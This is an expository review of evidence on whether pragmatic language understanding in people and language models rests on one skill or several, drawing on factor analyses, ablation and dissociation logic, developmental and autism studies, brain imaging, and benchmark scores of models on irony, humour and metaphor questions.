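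The simplest form of this method can miss a real factor when the factors are strongly correlated. In the four-task example, if the two factors correlate at 0.3, the second dimension explains 31 percent of the variation. That is more than the roughly 25 percent it explains in random data, so researchers would keep it. If the factors correlate at 0.9, the second dimension explains only 12 percent, and researchers would report one factor even though two produced the scores. Testing more people or models wouldn't correct this error.

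Pragmatic scores may also correlate because every test requires reading, or because larger models do better at almost everything. Kearns finds that the capabilities researchers extract from benchmark scores are often little more than a proxy for model size. Researchers can remove such influences statistically. Suppose irony and metaphor scores correlate at 0.64, and each correlates at 0.7 with a test of general knowledge. Among test-takers with equal general knowledge, the correlation between irony and metaphor would be about 0.29. If each correlated with general knowledge at 0.8 instead, that correlation would be zero.

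Researchers can also remove too much when they control for other skills. Wilson and Bishop suggest that children's pragmatic and language skills may interact continually as they develop. If working out what speakers mean helps children learn words, controlling for vocabulary also removes part of the pragmatic skill from the scores.

Correlations between test scores cannot reveal an ability that all the test-takers have to the same degree. For example, people need to hear to pass a spoken test of irony, but no hearing factor will appear if everyone in the study hears well. Similarly, language models could share a mechanism that every pragmatic phenomenon depends on, but the correlations would not show it if it worked equally well in all the models. To find it, researchers would have to change something inside a model or in its training.

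### Transfer of training

If irony and white lies depend on the same skill, practice with irony should also improve performance on white lies. Such an improvement is more direct evidence than a correlation, because the researchers decide what changes, but it is still not easy to interpret. For example, Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a neural network that learned to convert written words into sounds. Partway through its training, he gave it extra practice on single words and measured the effect on its pronunciation of "tint".

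Practice on "dint" improved the network's pronunciation of "tint", because the two words rhyme. Practice on "pint" made it worse, because the same letters need a different vowel. Practice on "comb" had little effect. Practice on the made-up word "wint" also had little effect, even though it rhymes with "tint", because the network already pronounced "wint" almost perfectly and had almost nothing left to learn from it.

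The lack of transfer from "wint" therefore doesn't mean that the network handled the two words separately. A model that already understands nearly all the irony in its training examples might likewise learn too little from them to improve on anything else. The harm from "pint" shows that the two words used some of the same connections but needed different settings. Similarly, a model that gets worse at white lies after training on irony may be using some of the same mechanisms for both.

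Positive transfer may not reflect a shared pragmatic skill, because a model that practises on multiple-choice questions about irony may get better at multiple-choice questions in general. To rule this out, researchers can train another copy of the model on literal questions in the same format. Only improvement beyond the second copy's would count as evidence of a shared skill.

### Selective damage

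Neuropsychologists study which abilities people lose after brain injuries. In a single dissociation, a patient does much better on one task than on another. In a double dissociation, a second patient shows the opposite pattern. In an example Bullinaria gives from reading, a patient known as KT could read all regular words and made-up words but only 47 percent of irregular words. Another, WB, could read 90 percent of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones.

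A single dissociation may only reflect that one test is harder than the other. If an injury reduced someone's ability from 3 to 1 in the one-ability model, their score on indirect requests would fall by 10 points and their score on irony by 38. The injury would seem to have affected mainly irony, even though both scores depend on the same ability.

A double dissociation is stronger evidence, but only if the patients' scores cross. Suppose one patient gets 90 percent on irony and 70 percent on metaphor, while another gets 20 and 40 percent. Each patient does better on a different task, but the first outscores the second on both, so a single ability could explain the results if irony scores fall more steeply than metaphor scores as the damage gets worse. KT and WB are a more convincing case because KT was better than WB at made-up words and worse at irregular ones.

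*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023), a paper on conscious perception, proves that no change in conditions can raise one measure and lower another if both depend on a single source and neither falls when that source increases.

A conclusion drawn from a double dissociation requires much weaker assumptions than a claim that some ability has stayed the same. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, compare a measure to a barometer. Inferring from a steady needle that the air pressure hasn't changed requires assuming that the needle never sticks, while trusting a double dissociation requires only that it doesn't systematically move the wrong way. A language model's irony score might likewise stay the same after damage even if the ability has changed, especially if nearly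 all the questions were easy.

Researchers can damage a language model by switching off chosen units, which is called ablation. If switching off one set of units harms irony but not metaphor, and switching off another set does the reverse, irony and metaphor must depend on those units to different degrees. But neither set is necessarily devoted to just one of them. Bullinaria discusses a network built by David Plaut that linked the spelling, meaning and sound of 40 words. Damage in one place mainly affected abstract words, and damage in another mainly affected concrete words. Both parts helped to process both kinds of word, but the concrete words had richer representations and relied more on one of the parts.

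The psychologist Nick Chater concludes that researchers can't use double dissociations as a general method for discovering separate modules. He adds that even a single dissociation can be valuable if whole classes of theory can't reproduce it.

Artificial networks can also produce misleading dissociations. In very small networks, single units may matter so much that removing a few harms one task or another largely by chance. Bullinaria reports that double dissociations of this kind disappeared in larger networks. He also found that damage harmed performance less on items that had appeared more often in training. If irony is more common than white lies in a language model's training text, the model's performance on irony might be more robust for that reason alone.

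### What can distort the results

Short tests make skills look more separate than they are. Wilson and Bishop's 36-question implicature test had a reliability of 0.80, on a scale where 1 means scores contain no random error. By a standard formula, a five-question version would have a reliability of about 0.36, so two such versions would correlate at only about 0.36 even if they measured exactly the same ability. Short tests can also produce false crossovers, because a model that would get 70 percent right in the long run will often score as low as 60 percent or as high as 80 percent on 20 questions. Language models don't get tired, so researchers can largely avoid this problem by asking more questions.

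More questions won't help if they are too easy. In a pilot study, Wilson and Bishop gave adults a grammar test, and the average score was 19.3 out of 20. Such scores barely differ from person to person, so they can't correlate strongly with anything. The researchers analysed response times instead, but these were only loosely related to the other language scores, perhaps because the questions demanded so little knowledge of grammar.

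A shared answer format, by contrast, makes skills look more alike. A model that tends to pick the first of the numbered answers in Hu and colleagues' questions, or has trouble connecting numbers to answers, will lose points on every phenomenon. Wilson and Bishop guarded against this kind of problem with control questions. In one implicature question, a character is asked whether she could hear the police and replies that lots of trains were going past. In the matching control, a character is asked whether he saw the policemen and replies that he saw them standing on the platform. Someone who fails the control probably has a problem other than implicature.

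Statistical tests usually assume that each test-taker provides independent evidence, but many language models are closely related. *PhyloLM* (2024) describes a way to estimate how closely by comparing models' outputs. The estimated distances between models predicted about 48 percent of the variation in benchmark scores on average. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models write by checking how well their responses compress together. Pairs that wrote more alike were more likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten sets of tests, even after allowing for accuracy and for similarity in what the responses meant.

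A hundred models from a few families can therefore provide much less information than a hundred unrelated people. In one study Kearns describes, researchers started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept only 591 after removing redundant ones. Researchers can also repeat the analysis, leaving out a different family each time. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports such a check on a personality questionnaire for models. The factors stayed largely the same, but leaving out one particular family did change them. Kearns also notes that commercial developers may release only the models that do well in their own tests, in which case the sample isn't representative of the models that exist.

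Models may have seen test questions and answers during training. If a whole set of pragmatic questions was in the training data, models that memorised it will do well on every phenomenon, and the scores will suggest a general factor. If only the irony questions were in the data, irony will seem to be a separate skill.

Small changes in the test procedure can also affect scores. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, substantially altered models' scores. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) used pragmatic questions from Hu and colleagues to compare several ways of obtaining a model's answer, including free writing, the probabilities of the answer options and ratings on a scale. The answers depended on the method, both within a single model and across models. If researchers score irony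 by one method and metaphor by another, they may mistake the effect of the method for a difference in skill.

### The most telling design

The best study would combine correlations, training and ablation, because each can rule out explanations that the others leave open. It would need several tests of each phenomenon, so that an irony factor couldn't just reflect the peculiarities of one set of questions. The questions should be new, vary in difficulty and come in at least two answer formats, which should be the same for every phenomenon. Each question should have a literal counterpart of similar length and wording.

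Researchers would give these tests to several hundred language models from many families, along with tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Before seeing the scores, they would register competing predictions, such as a single pragmatic factor, separate social and linguistic factors, or no pragmatic factor beyond general ability. They would then check whether the best-fitting prediction still fit the scores when they left out each family in turn.

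The factor results would also predict how training and ablation affect individual models. If irony and white lies share a factor that metaphor doesn't load on, training a model on irony should raise its white-lie scores more than its metaphor scores, and more than training on literal questions does. Ablating the units most active during irony should lower white-lie scores too, while ablating the same number of random units should not.

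The clearest evidence for several skills would be a crossover, found in unrelated models and in both answer formats, in which one ablation lowers irony scores more than metaphor scores and another does the reverse. Each ablation would also have to lower scores on its target phenomenon more than the other ablation does, while leaving scores on the literal questions almost unchanged.

Showing that there is only one skill would be harder, because a study can always miss a difference. Researchers would have to try many ablations, from mild to severe, and plot the scores for each pair of phenomena against each other. If the points in each plot stayed on a single curve while scores on the literal questions held steady, one pragmatic skill would be the simplest explanation.

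## Studies of people who took many pragmatic tests

Psychologists usually count pragmatic skills by giving a large group of people a set of tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. In December 2025 a team at MIT published an unusually extensive study of this kind, *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use*, and concluded that there are three. Other studies of adults, children and autistic people support some of the divisions it found and raise doubts about others.

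### The three components

Evelina Fedorenko and Edward Gibson led the study, which they conceived about ten years earlier. They relied on differences between people's scores because, according to MIT News, their tasks did not suit a brain scanner. Scans could have shown whether different pragmatic tasks activate different brain regions.

Olessia Jouravlev, who ran the first half of the study, collected existing tests and wrote many more. MIT News reports 20 tests in total, while the abstract of an early version of the paper, *A tripartite structure of pragmatic language abilities*, reports 18. Nautilus' *The 3 Ways We Read Between the Lines* (2025) lists irony, indirect requests, polite deceits, metaphor and humour among the topics the tests covered. Some tests checked whether people could draw meaning from intonation. For example, someone who says "I wanted blue and black socks", with the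 stress on "black", implies that the listener forgot the black ones.

The participants, recruited online, took about eight hours to finish, or roughly 25 minutes per task. The length of the tests is a strength of the study, since longer tests are more reliable. The first sample of 376 people was also large enough to measure correlations fairly precisely, with a standard error of about 0.05 for a correlation of 0.2.

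After controlling for IQ, the researchers ran an exploratory factor analysis, and the tasks formed three clusters.

| Component | What the listener or reader has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social conventions | Recognise what people usually intend by an indirect or non-literal remark | Indirect requests and irony |
| Intonation | Use the melody of speech to identify an emotion or a contrast | The stress on "black" in the remark about socks |
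| Causal reasoning from world knowledge | Work out how events are connected | Seeing that Mary's palms were sweaty because her exam was about to start |

Other researchers have begun to sort test questions by these components. *Hey, guess what* (2026), a study of what people infer about how typical something is, used 18 PragMega questions to screen its participants. The researchers classed the twelve questions on implicatures and indirect requests as social conventions and the six on coherence as world knowledge. They left out intonation because their experiment used only text.

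The clusters group together phenomena that linguists list separately. People who were good at understanding irony also tended to be good at understanding indirect requests, although the two work quite differently in theory. An ironic speaker means the opposite of the words, whereas someone who hints that a room is cold does think it is cold and wants something done about it. Relevance theory allowed that irony might be a separate skill, since the listener also has to notice the speaker's dismissive attitude, but the MIT results give this idea little support.

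The separate component for causal reasoning is also a minor problem for relevance theory, which proposes a single procedure for working out whatever a speaker leaves unsaid. Its defenders could reply that people use the same procedure for causal and other inferences but differ in what they know about the world. The Rational Speech Act model allows for this, so the MIT results don't count against that model.

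Sammy Floyd ran the second half of the study with 400 new participants, and largely the same three clusters emerged. In this half, the researchers also found that neither the use of sound nor differences in auditory processing explained the intonation cluster. They checked because poor hearing or a noisy room could lower a person's scores on all the intonation tasks, which would make the scores cluster even if interpreting intonation were not a distinct skill.

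They also pooled the two samples and applied Bayesian factor analysis, which estimates how probable different loadings are instead of giving one best value for each. The result was again much the same, so the clusters are unlikely to have arisen by chance. But the same laboratory tested both samples with its own battery, so the replication can't show that a different set of tasks would divide in the same way.

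### What IQ and the labels leave open

The researchers controlled for IQ, so the clusters don't simply reflect which tasks demand the most general intelligence. But controlling for IQ can also make the clusters look more separate. Suppose, with invented figures, that every task correlates with IQ at 0.6, two tasks from the same cluster correlate with each other at 0.6, and two from different clusters correlate at 0.5. The clusters would be barely visible. Among people with the same IQ, though, these two correlations between tasks would be 0.38 and 0.22, and the clusters would be much easier to see.

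The 0.5 figure is useful for predicting how well someone understands irony from their coherence score, while the 0.22 figure is useful for judging whether pragmatic skills divide once general intelligence is controlled for. The MIT study mainly addresses the second question, and its three components are compatible with a substantial general ability that helps with all of them.

The names of the components are less certain than the clusters. Factor analysis shows which tasks go together but not why, and the researchers chose the names after seeing the results. *A tripartite structure* describes them as a "post-hoc" interpretation. The wording also changed slightly, from "understanding" social conventions in the early abstract to "adherence" to them in the later one. "Adherence" sounds more like behaving properly than like comprehension.

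The social component could about as well be called theory of mind, or tact. Nautilus reports that the MIT team believes it involves reasoning about other people's mental states and helps people maintain rapport and "save face". The names lead to different predictions about how people could improve. If the component is mostly knowledge of customs, people should improve by learning how others in their community make requests and jokes, whereas if it is mostly theory of mind, practice in reasoning about beliefs should help more.

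Wilson and Bishop criticise two older tests for focusing on politeness and social rules, which they distinguish from pragmatics in the linguist's sense of inferring meaning from context. Someone might know that "Are you going out?" is a common way to ask for a favour but be unable to work out an unfamiliar hint. By their definition, only working out the hint would clearly count as pragmatic inference.

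The MIT team describes pragmatic language use as "relatively low-dimensional" because three components, whatever they are best called, summarise how people differ on about 20 tasks. The study is therefore evidence against both a single skill for all pragmatic phenomena and a separate skill for each one.

### Vocabulary, grammar and theory of mind

Other studies have tested whether pragmatic skill is distinct from knowledge of words and grammar. Before Wilson and Bishop's study, two reviews had concluded that conversational skills are closely related to these core language abilities. Wilson and Bishop suspected that the tests partly explained this relationship. The Test of Pragmatic Language, for example, requires people to say something suitable for a situation, so people who have trouble putting sentences together may do badly even if they understand the situation.

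Wilson and Bishop designed a test that requires as little vocabulary and grammar as possible. People watch 57 cartoons, each about eight seconds long, in which one character speaks and another replies in six to eight simple words. They then hear a question about what the reply meant and have five seconds to answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". In 37 of the cartoons, the reply only implies the answer.

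In ten other questions, the reply leaves the matter open, so the correct answer is "don't know". For example, one character asks whether the police spoke to anyone else, and the other says, "I wasn't watching them much." Because "don't know" is sometimes correct, someone who misses an implicature can choose it instead of guessing. On average, people got 87.5 percent of these questions right, and 95.4 percent of the control questions with more explicit replies, so most participants evidently understood the task.

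In Wilson and Bishop's study, where two factors fitted better than one, implicature correlated only weakly with vocabulary, at about 0.2. *Pragmatics partially segregated from Theory of Mind*, a brain-imaging paper from 2025, compares this figure with an earlier study by Bendtz and colleagues, in which vocabulary correlated at 0.32 with one pragmatic test and at 0.44 with another. But only 61 people took the vocabulary test, so the difference between the studies could be due to chance.

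These correlations suggest that pragmatic inference is more than knowing words and grammar, but they provide little evidence about whether there are several kinds of it. The MIT team found that reasoning about causes formed its own cluster, whereas Wilson and Bishop's story comprehension test fitted better on the social factor. These results need not conflict, because a factor can appear only if at least two tests share it. Wilson and Bishop had only one story test, so they could not have found a causal component, and the test had to go with one of the two factors in their model or count mostly as error.

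The relation between pragmatics and theory of mind is less clear. Wilson and Bishop follow relevance theory in treating pragmatic inference as a specialised part of theory of mind, and in their study implicature grouped with other tests of social understanding. But Bendtz and colleagues, who tested 199 young adults, found no correlation between theory of mind and either of their pragmatic tests, one on intonation and the other on audience design (adapting what you say to what your listener knows).

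Adapting to a listener's knowledge probably requires some theory of mind. Bendtz and colleagues probably found no correlation between pragmatic skill and theory of mind because of the test they used, in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Someone could be good at reading faces without being especially good at keeping track of what others know. The absence of a correlation shows that pragmatic skill is not the same as recognising mental states from eyes, but it doesn't rule out a connection with reasoning about beliefs.

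General reasoning may matter more than social skill for some inferences. *Hey, guess what* concerns atypicality inferences, which arise when a speaker mentions something that normally goes without saying. If you hear that a friend went to the supermarket and paid, you may conclude that he doesn't usually pay. In a doctoral dissertation on these inferences, Ryzhova found some evidence of a link with reasoning ability, but no reliable link with executive functions (the abilities people use to control their attention and actions), social traits or experience of language.

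Ryzhova also had people draw these inferences while doing a second task that took up their attention or working memory. They drew about as many under a heavy load as under a light one. This is evidence that limits on attention and memory don't explain all pragmatic scores, at least for this type of inference in these participants. Among healthy older adults, though, working memory predicts how well people understand figurative language, stories, humour and implicatures. Memory often varies more among older people, so it may affect their pragmatic scores even if it makes little difference among younger people.

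*Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* uses a game in which one player sends a message and the other decides which of several objects it refers to, as in the earlier example of the friend with glasses. The messages were symbols rather than words, so vocabulary could not help. The study reports effects of logical reasoning and theory of mind. If the same holds for games with words, two people could get the same low score for different reasons, one because of weak logic and the other because of weak social reasoning.

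### Evidence from children

Studies of children can show whether pragmatic skills are separate from the start or divide later. Bohn and colleagues (2023) developed six pragmatic tasks for children aged three to five and tested them on 228 German speakers. They used two of their three studies to check that the tasks were reliable, because earlier research had used small samples and poor tests. The tasks measured stable differences between children, and the researchers used a computational model to trace these differences to an underlying pragmatic ability.

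Pragmatic ability looks less unified in older children. When almost 400 children aged 7 to 13 took a set of online tests, their scores on the pragmatic tests correlated only weakly with one another, which suggests several related skills more than a single ability. These skills were closely related to vocabulary and grammar but separable from them.

The two groups took different tests, so their results don't establish that one early ability splits into several as children grow. Few three-year-olds could answer questions about irony, so their tasks mostly involve working out which object or person a speaker means. The unified result in young children could therefore reflect a narrower range of tasks. The weak correlations among the older children could also be partly due to random error in short tests. To find out whether skills divide, researchers would have to give the same children overlapping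 sets of tasks over several years.

Pragmatics may also become more distinct from core language as children grow older. *The Role of Social and Emotional Adjustment*, a study of how early experiences affect children's language, cites research in which pragmatics became distinguishable from vocabulary and grammar by age six or seven. This is compatible with Wilson and Bishop's suggestion that the two kinds of skill help each other develop.

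Matthews, Biney and Abbot-Smith (2018) reviewed research on why some children are better at pragmatics than others. They found links with language skills and with theory of mind (understanding other minds). The links with theory of mind were particularly found for irony and for discourse contingency (making a reply follow on from what the other person said). Fewer studies had examined executive functions, and the evidence was mixed. If theory of mind matters more for irony than for other pragmatic skills, a single ability can't easily explain the differences between children.

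Matthews and colleagues put a data-based taxonomy of pragmatic skills at the top of their list of goals for future research. The MIT study attempts to build one for adults. We can't assume that its three components also describe children, who are still learning the conventions and facts that adults rely on.

### Evidence from autism and language impairment

If pragmatic understanding draws on several abilities, people with different conditions should have trouble with different phenomena. Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos developed their distinction between linguistic-pragmatics and social-pragmatics partly by comparing studies of autistic children with studies of children with specific language impairment. Children with this impairment struggle with vocabulary and grammar but have no particular difficulty with theory of mind.

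The clearest evidence comes from the psychologist Courtenay Norbury, who tested how well autistic and non-autistic children understood metaphors and idioms. Children with a language impairment had difficulty whether or not they were autistic, while autistic children without a language impairment did as well as typically developing children. Language skills and world knowledge predicted the scores, but theory of mind did not.

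A later meta-analysis of figurative language supports the same conclusion, since autistic and typically developing groups did not differ significantly when researchers had matched them for language ability. Autistic children also do as well as others at objecting to "some of the apples are inside the boxes" when all of them are, and those with higher verbal IQs do better. But the studies behind this last finding did not measure theory of mind, so they can't rule out that it plays a part.

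Understanding irony seems to depend partly on theory of mind. Autistic and typically developing children who pass false-belief tests are more likely to understand ironic remarks. False-belief tests use stories and questions, so language skills could explain some of this link. Still, Norbury found no such role for theory of mind in understanding metaphor, which is a good reason to suspect that metaphor and irony require different skills.

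Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos hold that irony requires theory of mind as well as grammar and vocabulary. On their account, an autistic child with good language could understand metaphor but miss irony, while a child with a severe language impairment would have trouble with both. Nobody should reliably understand irony but miss metaphor, so this pattern is weaker than a double dissociation. The same pattern would appear if there were only one pragmatic ability and irony were simply harder. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by using metaphors that typically developing children find at least as hard as irony. If Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos are right, autistic children with good language should still do better on the metaphors.

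The evidence is mixed on whether autistic people understand indirect requests. Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos cite one study in which they had difficulty and another, *Children with autism understand indirect speech acts*, in which children acted out their responses. The form of the request could explain the conflict. "Can you close the window?" is so common that a child may learn it as a fixed way of asking, but with "it's cold in here" the child has to work out what the speaker wants.

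If some autistic people understand indirect requests well but have persistent trouble with irony, the two abilities are at least partly separable, even though the MIT team found them in one cluster. The cluster could still be correct, since most adults probably learn both from the same years of conversation. MIT News reports that the battery could help establish which difficulties autistic people have and how serious they are. A study using it for this purpose would be particularly informative if it included both familiar and unfamiliar forms of request.

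### Evidence from brain imaging

Hauptman, Blank and Fedorenko (2023), in *Non-literal language processing is jointly supported…*, combined 74 brain-imaging experiments totalling 1,430 participants. Each experiment had compared non-literal language with a literal equivalent, and together they covered ten phenomena, including metaphor, irony and indirect speech. The researchers checked whether the extra brain activity for non-literal language fell within networks that other studies had mapped.

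Most of the brain activity associated with understanding non-literal language fell within two networks, the one that processes language in general and the one that people use to think about other minds. Little fell within a third network, which becomes active during many kinds of demanding tasks. Non-literal language therefore doesn't seem to require its own brain system, and understanding it is probably not just a harder form of reading. The finding also fits Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos's claim that language and theory of mind both contribute to pragmatic inference.

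However, results pooled over ten phenomena can't show whether they all use the two networks to the same extent. Metaphor might rely mainly on one network and irony mainly on the other, and the pooled results would still show both. Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos cite a study in which understanding irony activated the same regions as reasoning about minds. Without a comparable result for metaphor in the same people, it is hard to know whether irony differs from metaphor in this respect.

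*Pragmatics partially segregated from Theory of Mind* uses scans of participants who are resting, not doing a task, to look for brain regions whose activity rises and falls together. It concludes that pragmatics and theory of mind are partly separate. This can be reconciled with the meta-analysis, because two systems can work together during a task and still be distinct. The networks in these studies are also large, so shared activity within one of them does not prove that two phenomena use the same process.

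Theorists have not yet explained why pragmatic phenomena differ in the brain. *Neuropragmatics*, a recent review, notes that current models either treat pragmatic processing as one general process or focus on a single type of phenomenon. It raises the possibility of a hierarchical model in which, for example, some processes serve every phenomenon and more specialised ones serve only a few. That version would correspond to a general factor with narrower factors beneath it. The MIT team hopes to find out whether its three components correspond to different brain regions, but so far the evidence for them is only behavioural.

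### How the choice of tasks and people affects the number of skills

A study can find only the skills its tasks require. Intonation became a component because the MIT team included several tasks that depended on it. With only one such task, the team would have missed it, as Wilson and Bishop missed causal reasoning in their study.

The opposite problem can arise if researchers include many similar tasks. Five tests of polite lies that all use short stories about disappointing gifts would probably form a tight cluster, and someone might conclude that people have a skill for polite lies. Researchers have no agreed list of phenomena for deciding which tasks belong in a battery. *Validation of PleaseApp*, which describes a test for children, notes that the supposed parts of pragmatics vary between fields such as linguistics, psychology and speech therapy.

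Scores on a French-language test battery for teenagers and adults fit a single factor. This result may differ from the MIT results because the tasks were different or because of the ages of the people who took the test. Their accuracy improved from age 14 until about 25 to 30, and declined after 70 on some tasks.

A wide range of ages can make unrelated skills look related. For example, two tests might have nothing in common except that people improve on both as they grow up. If teenagers average 60 on each test and adults average 80, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, the two scores will correlate at 0.5 in a sample that is half teenagers and half adults, even if they don't correlate within either group. Researchers can avoid this by comparing people of similar ages or by controlling for age.

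Culture could affect the results in a similar way, but much less is known about it. The MIT battery was in English. Jouravlev, a native speaker of Russian, points out that Russian speakers tend to be more direct and may therefore process indirect requests differently from English speakers. A Russian speaker who missed an English-style hint might lack practice with this convention rather than the ability to work out what people mean. If a sample mixed people from both backgrounds, such differences could make the tasks that depend on English customs cluster together.

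*Pragmatics and Theory of Mind across cultures* reports that the order in which children develop theory of mind also varies between cultures. In some cultures, children understand that people can have different beliefs before they understand that someone may not know something, while in others they learn these in the opposite order. The pragmatic skills that depend on theory of mind may therefore develop differently across cultures.

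Of the three components, social conventions seems the most likely to vary between cultures. If people in a community often joked ironically but made requests directly, children there would get plenty of practice with irony but little with indirect requests, and the two might no longer cluster together. The MIT team has suggested testing people from different cultures, which would help show whether the link between the two reflects how the mind works or what English speakers tend to learn together.

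## How accurately language models handle each phenomenon

Researchers have tested language models on many of the questions that the MIT team wrote for people. The scores show which phenomena models handle poorly, but they are weaker evidence about whether the phenomena require separate skills, because a low score may only mean that the questions were difficult.

### An early comparison with people

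Hu and colleagues tested seven models on seven PragMega phenomena, with 20 to 40 questions on each, and compared them with 374 people who had answered nearly identical questions. The models are long out of date. The smallest, GPT-2, had 117 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers gave the models each question five times with the answers in different orders, so that a preference for a particular answer number would not be mistaken for understanding.

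One irony question is the earlier example of the father whose children are fighting in the car. The model has to choose what he means by "Oh, it is so pleasant here."

| Answer | Type of answer |
|---|---|
| He doesn't want to listen to his children's arguments | Correct |
| He enjoys listening to his children fighting | Literal |
| The air conditioning is cooling them down | Loosely associated with the story |
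| He has remembered his wife's birthday | Unrelated |

A model that guessed at random would be right 25 percent of the time. But the last two answers are easy to dismiss, and a model that guessed between the other two would be right 50 percent of the time without understanding irony.

The three smallest models did no better than chance. Models with more than a billion parameters were much more accurate on average, but training also mattered, since one 3-billion-parameter model clearly outscored another of the same size. The largest models beat chance on nearly every phenomenon and came close to human accuracy on some.

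Overall, the models did worst on humour, irony and flouted maxims. Even OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the best of the seven, chose the right punchline only 55 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues noticed that all three phenomena involve breaking an expectation, as when a punchline departs from an ordinary story. They suggested that models might fail to represent some of people's social expectations.

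If they were right, humour, irony and maxims might depend on a common skill that models lacked. But the humour questions were also hard because they had five possible answers and some required knowledge that has little to do with conversation. To see why it is funny for a dieter to ask for her pie in four pieces instead of eight, a model has to know that cutting a pie doesn't change the amount of pie.

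### Accuracy on constructed questions

Cao and colleagues published a larger test, PILAPS, in November 2026. It has 943 questions in English and 943 in Chinese, covering the seven PragMega phenomena and implicature. Most of them, 718 in each language, are implicature questions with two possible answers, usually yes and no. Only 165 in each language are constructed items, written by PragMega's designers. Of these, 40 concern coherence, 25 concern irony, and 20 concern each of the other five phenomena.

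The researchers tested eight models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemini and Llama families. They switched off or minimised the reasoning that some models do before answering, because it would have interfered with a comparison of prompts. The scores may therefore understate what those models can do in normal use. The table gives the results for the English constructed items.

| Phenomenon | Random guessing | Average of eight models | Gemini-3.5-Flash |
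|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect speech | 25% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Deceit | 25% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Metaphor | 20% | 75.6% | 98.3% |
| Coherence | 50% | 74.3% | 91.7% |
| Flouted maxims | 25% | 68.3% | 98.3% |
| Irony | 25% | 65.7% | 97.3% |
| Humour | 20% | 61.3% | 100% |
| All seven | | 73.6% | 97.5% |

The researchers left coherence out of this comparison because it is easier to guess, and accuracy on the remaining phenomena still differed by more than chance would explain. Humour, irony and maxims were again the hardest on average, several years after the first comparison and with entirely different models.

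The averages hide large differences between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 93 percent on humour, as high as its scores on indirect speech and deceit. Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, got 88 percent on indirect speech but only 23 percent on humour, barely better than guessing. Humour questions separate strong models from weak ones far better than indirect-speech questions do, and the low average for humour comes mainly from the weaker models.

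The four models with fewer than 10 billion parameters all scored between 49 and 53 percent on irony. They would score about the same by ruling out the irrelevant answers and guessing between the ironic and literal ones, so their scores may reflect very little understanding of the irony.

Cao and colleagues had language models adapt each English question to Chinese culture, and annotators then chose and revised the best version. The four models developed in China averaged 80 percent on the English metaphors and 89 percent on the Chinese ones, while their average on each of the other constructed phenomena changed by less than four points. This fits Bambini and Lecce's observation that metaphor depends more on vocabulary than irony does, since a model should learn more word associations in the language it was trained on most. However, the difference on metaphors amounts to about two questions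 per model, and the adapted metaphors may have been easier.

### Accuracy on television dialogue

Constructed test items are short and usually include only the details a reader needs. To test models on less tidy material, Cao and colleagues wrote questions about dialogue from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* for English and *My Own Swordsman* for Chinese. Each language had 20 questions per topic on humour, irony and maxims, and ten native speakers of each language answered the same questions. The English results follow.

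| Phenomenon | Eight models, constructed items | Eight models, television | Gemini-3.5-Flash, television | Native speakers, television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 61.3% | 41.7% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Irony | 65.7% | 54.4% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Flouted maxims | 68.3% | 52.7% | 86.7% | 79.0% |

Averaged over the three phenomena, every model did worse on television dialogue than on constructed items, in both languages. In English, the average drop ranged from 11 points for irony to 20 for humour, but chance could easily produce differences of that size between phenomena. Television dialogue may make an extra demand, such as keeping track of a longer exchange, that affects all three similarly. But with only 20 television questions on each phenomenon, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between them.

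Gemini beat the native speakers on all three phenomena in English. In Chinese, it averaged 90 percent and the native speakers averaged 82.5 percent. It trailed them only on maxims, by one point. None of the other seven models beat the native speakers on any phenomenon in English, although DeepSeek equalled them on irony.

The test's design may partly explain Gemini's lead over people. The participants were students at the University of Cambridge, who were told to follow their first, natural interpretation without overthinking. The correct answer to each humour question was the scriptwriters' punchline. In one question, a man has just broken up with his girlfriend, and a friend tells him to look on the bright side. The correct continuation is that there are only nine more months until Comic-Con, a convention for comic-book fans. This is much funnier to someone who knows that the characters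 are devoted to comics.

A model might also remember the scripts from its training. The researchers shortened the scenes and changed the characters' names to make them harder to recognise, but they kept the dialogue's original wording. Still, memory of famous scripts would probably not explain Gemini's near-perfect scores on the constructed items, and the best models now seem to handle these written tests about as well as people do.

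### Online comments and Indian languages

Models have more trouble with some other materials, such as indirect and playful social media comments. Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Really Didn't Get That?*, collected such comments from four Chinese platforms and produced 4,735 multiple-choice questions about them. Eight models averaged 68.7 percent accuracy, while people scored 90.8 percent on a random sample of 300 questions.

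In one example, a post advertises a way to immigrate on a religious visa and repeatedly stresses that applicants need money. Someone replies, "My Buddha ferries only the wealthy across." The reply changes one word of a saying about whom the Buddha saves, and "ferries" suggests both salvation and crossing a border. It combines wordplay, allusion and gentle mockery. A test organised by phenomenon would have to put it under one heading, but Hong and colleagues ask models to interpret the whole comment and do not report scores by phenomenon. Their results therefore show that models still have difficulty with this kind of language, but not which part of it causes the difficulty.

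Some of the difficulty also came from the questions, which the same eight models had drafted and people had then checked. The researchers scored each model only on questions the other models had drafted, and the eight scores behind the 68.7 percent average ranged from 59.7 to 81.4 percent. GPT 5.5 got 96 percent on questions drafted by Qwen3.5 but 31 percent on those drafted by Llama 4 Maverick. Skill at understanding comments should not depend so heavily on which model drafted the question. On the 343 questions that annotators had to revise, the models scored between 30 and 40 percent, but people got only 64 percent, so some of those questions may have had debatable answers.

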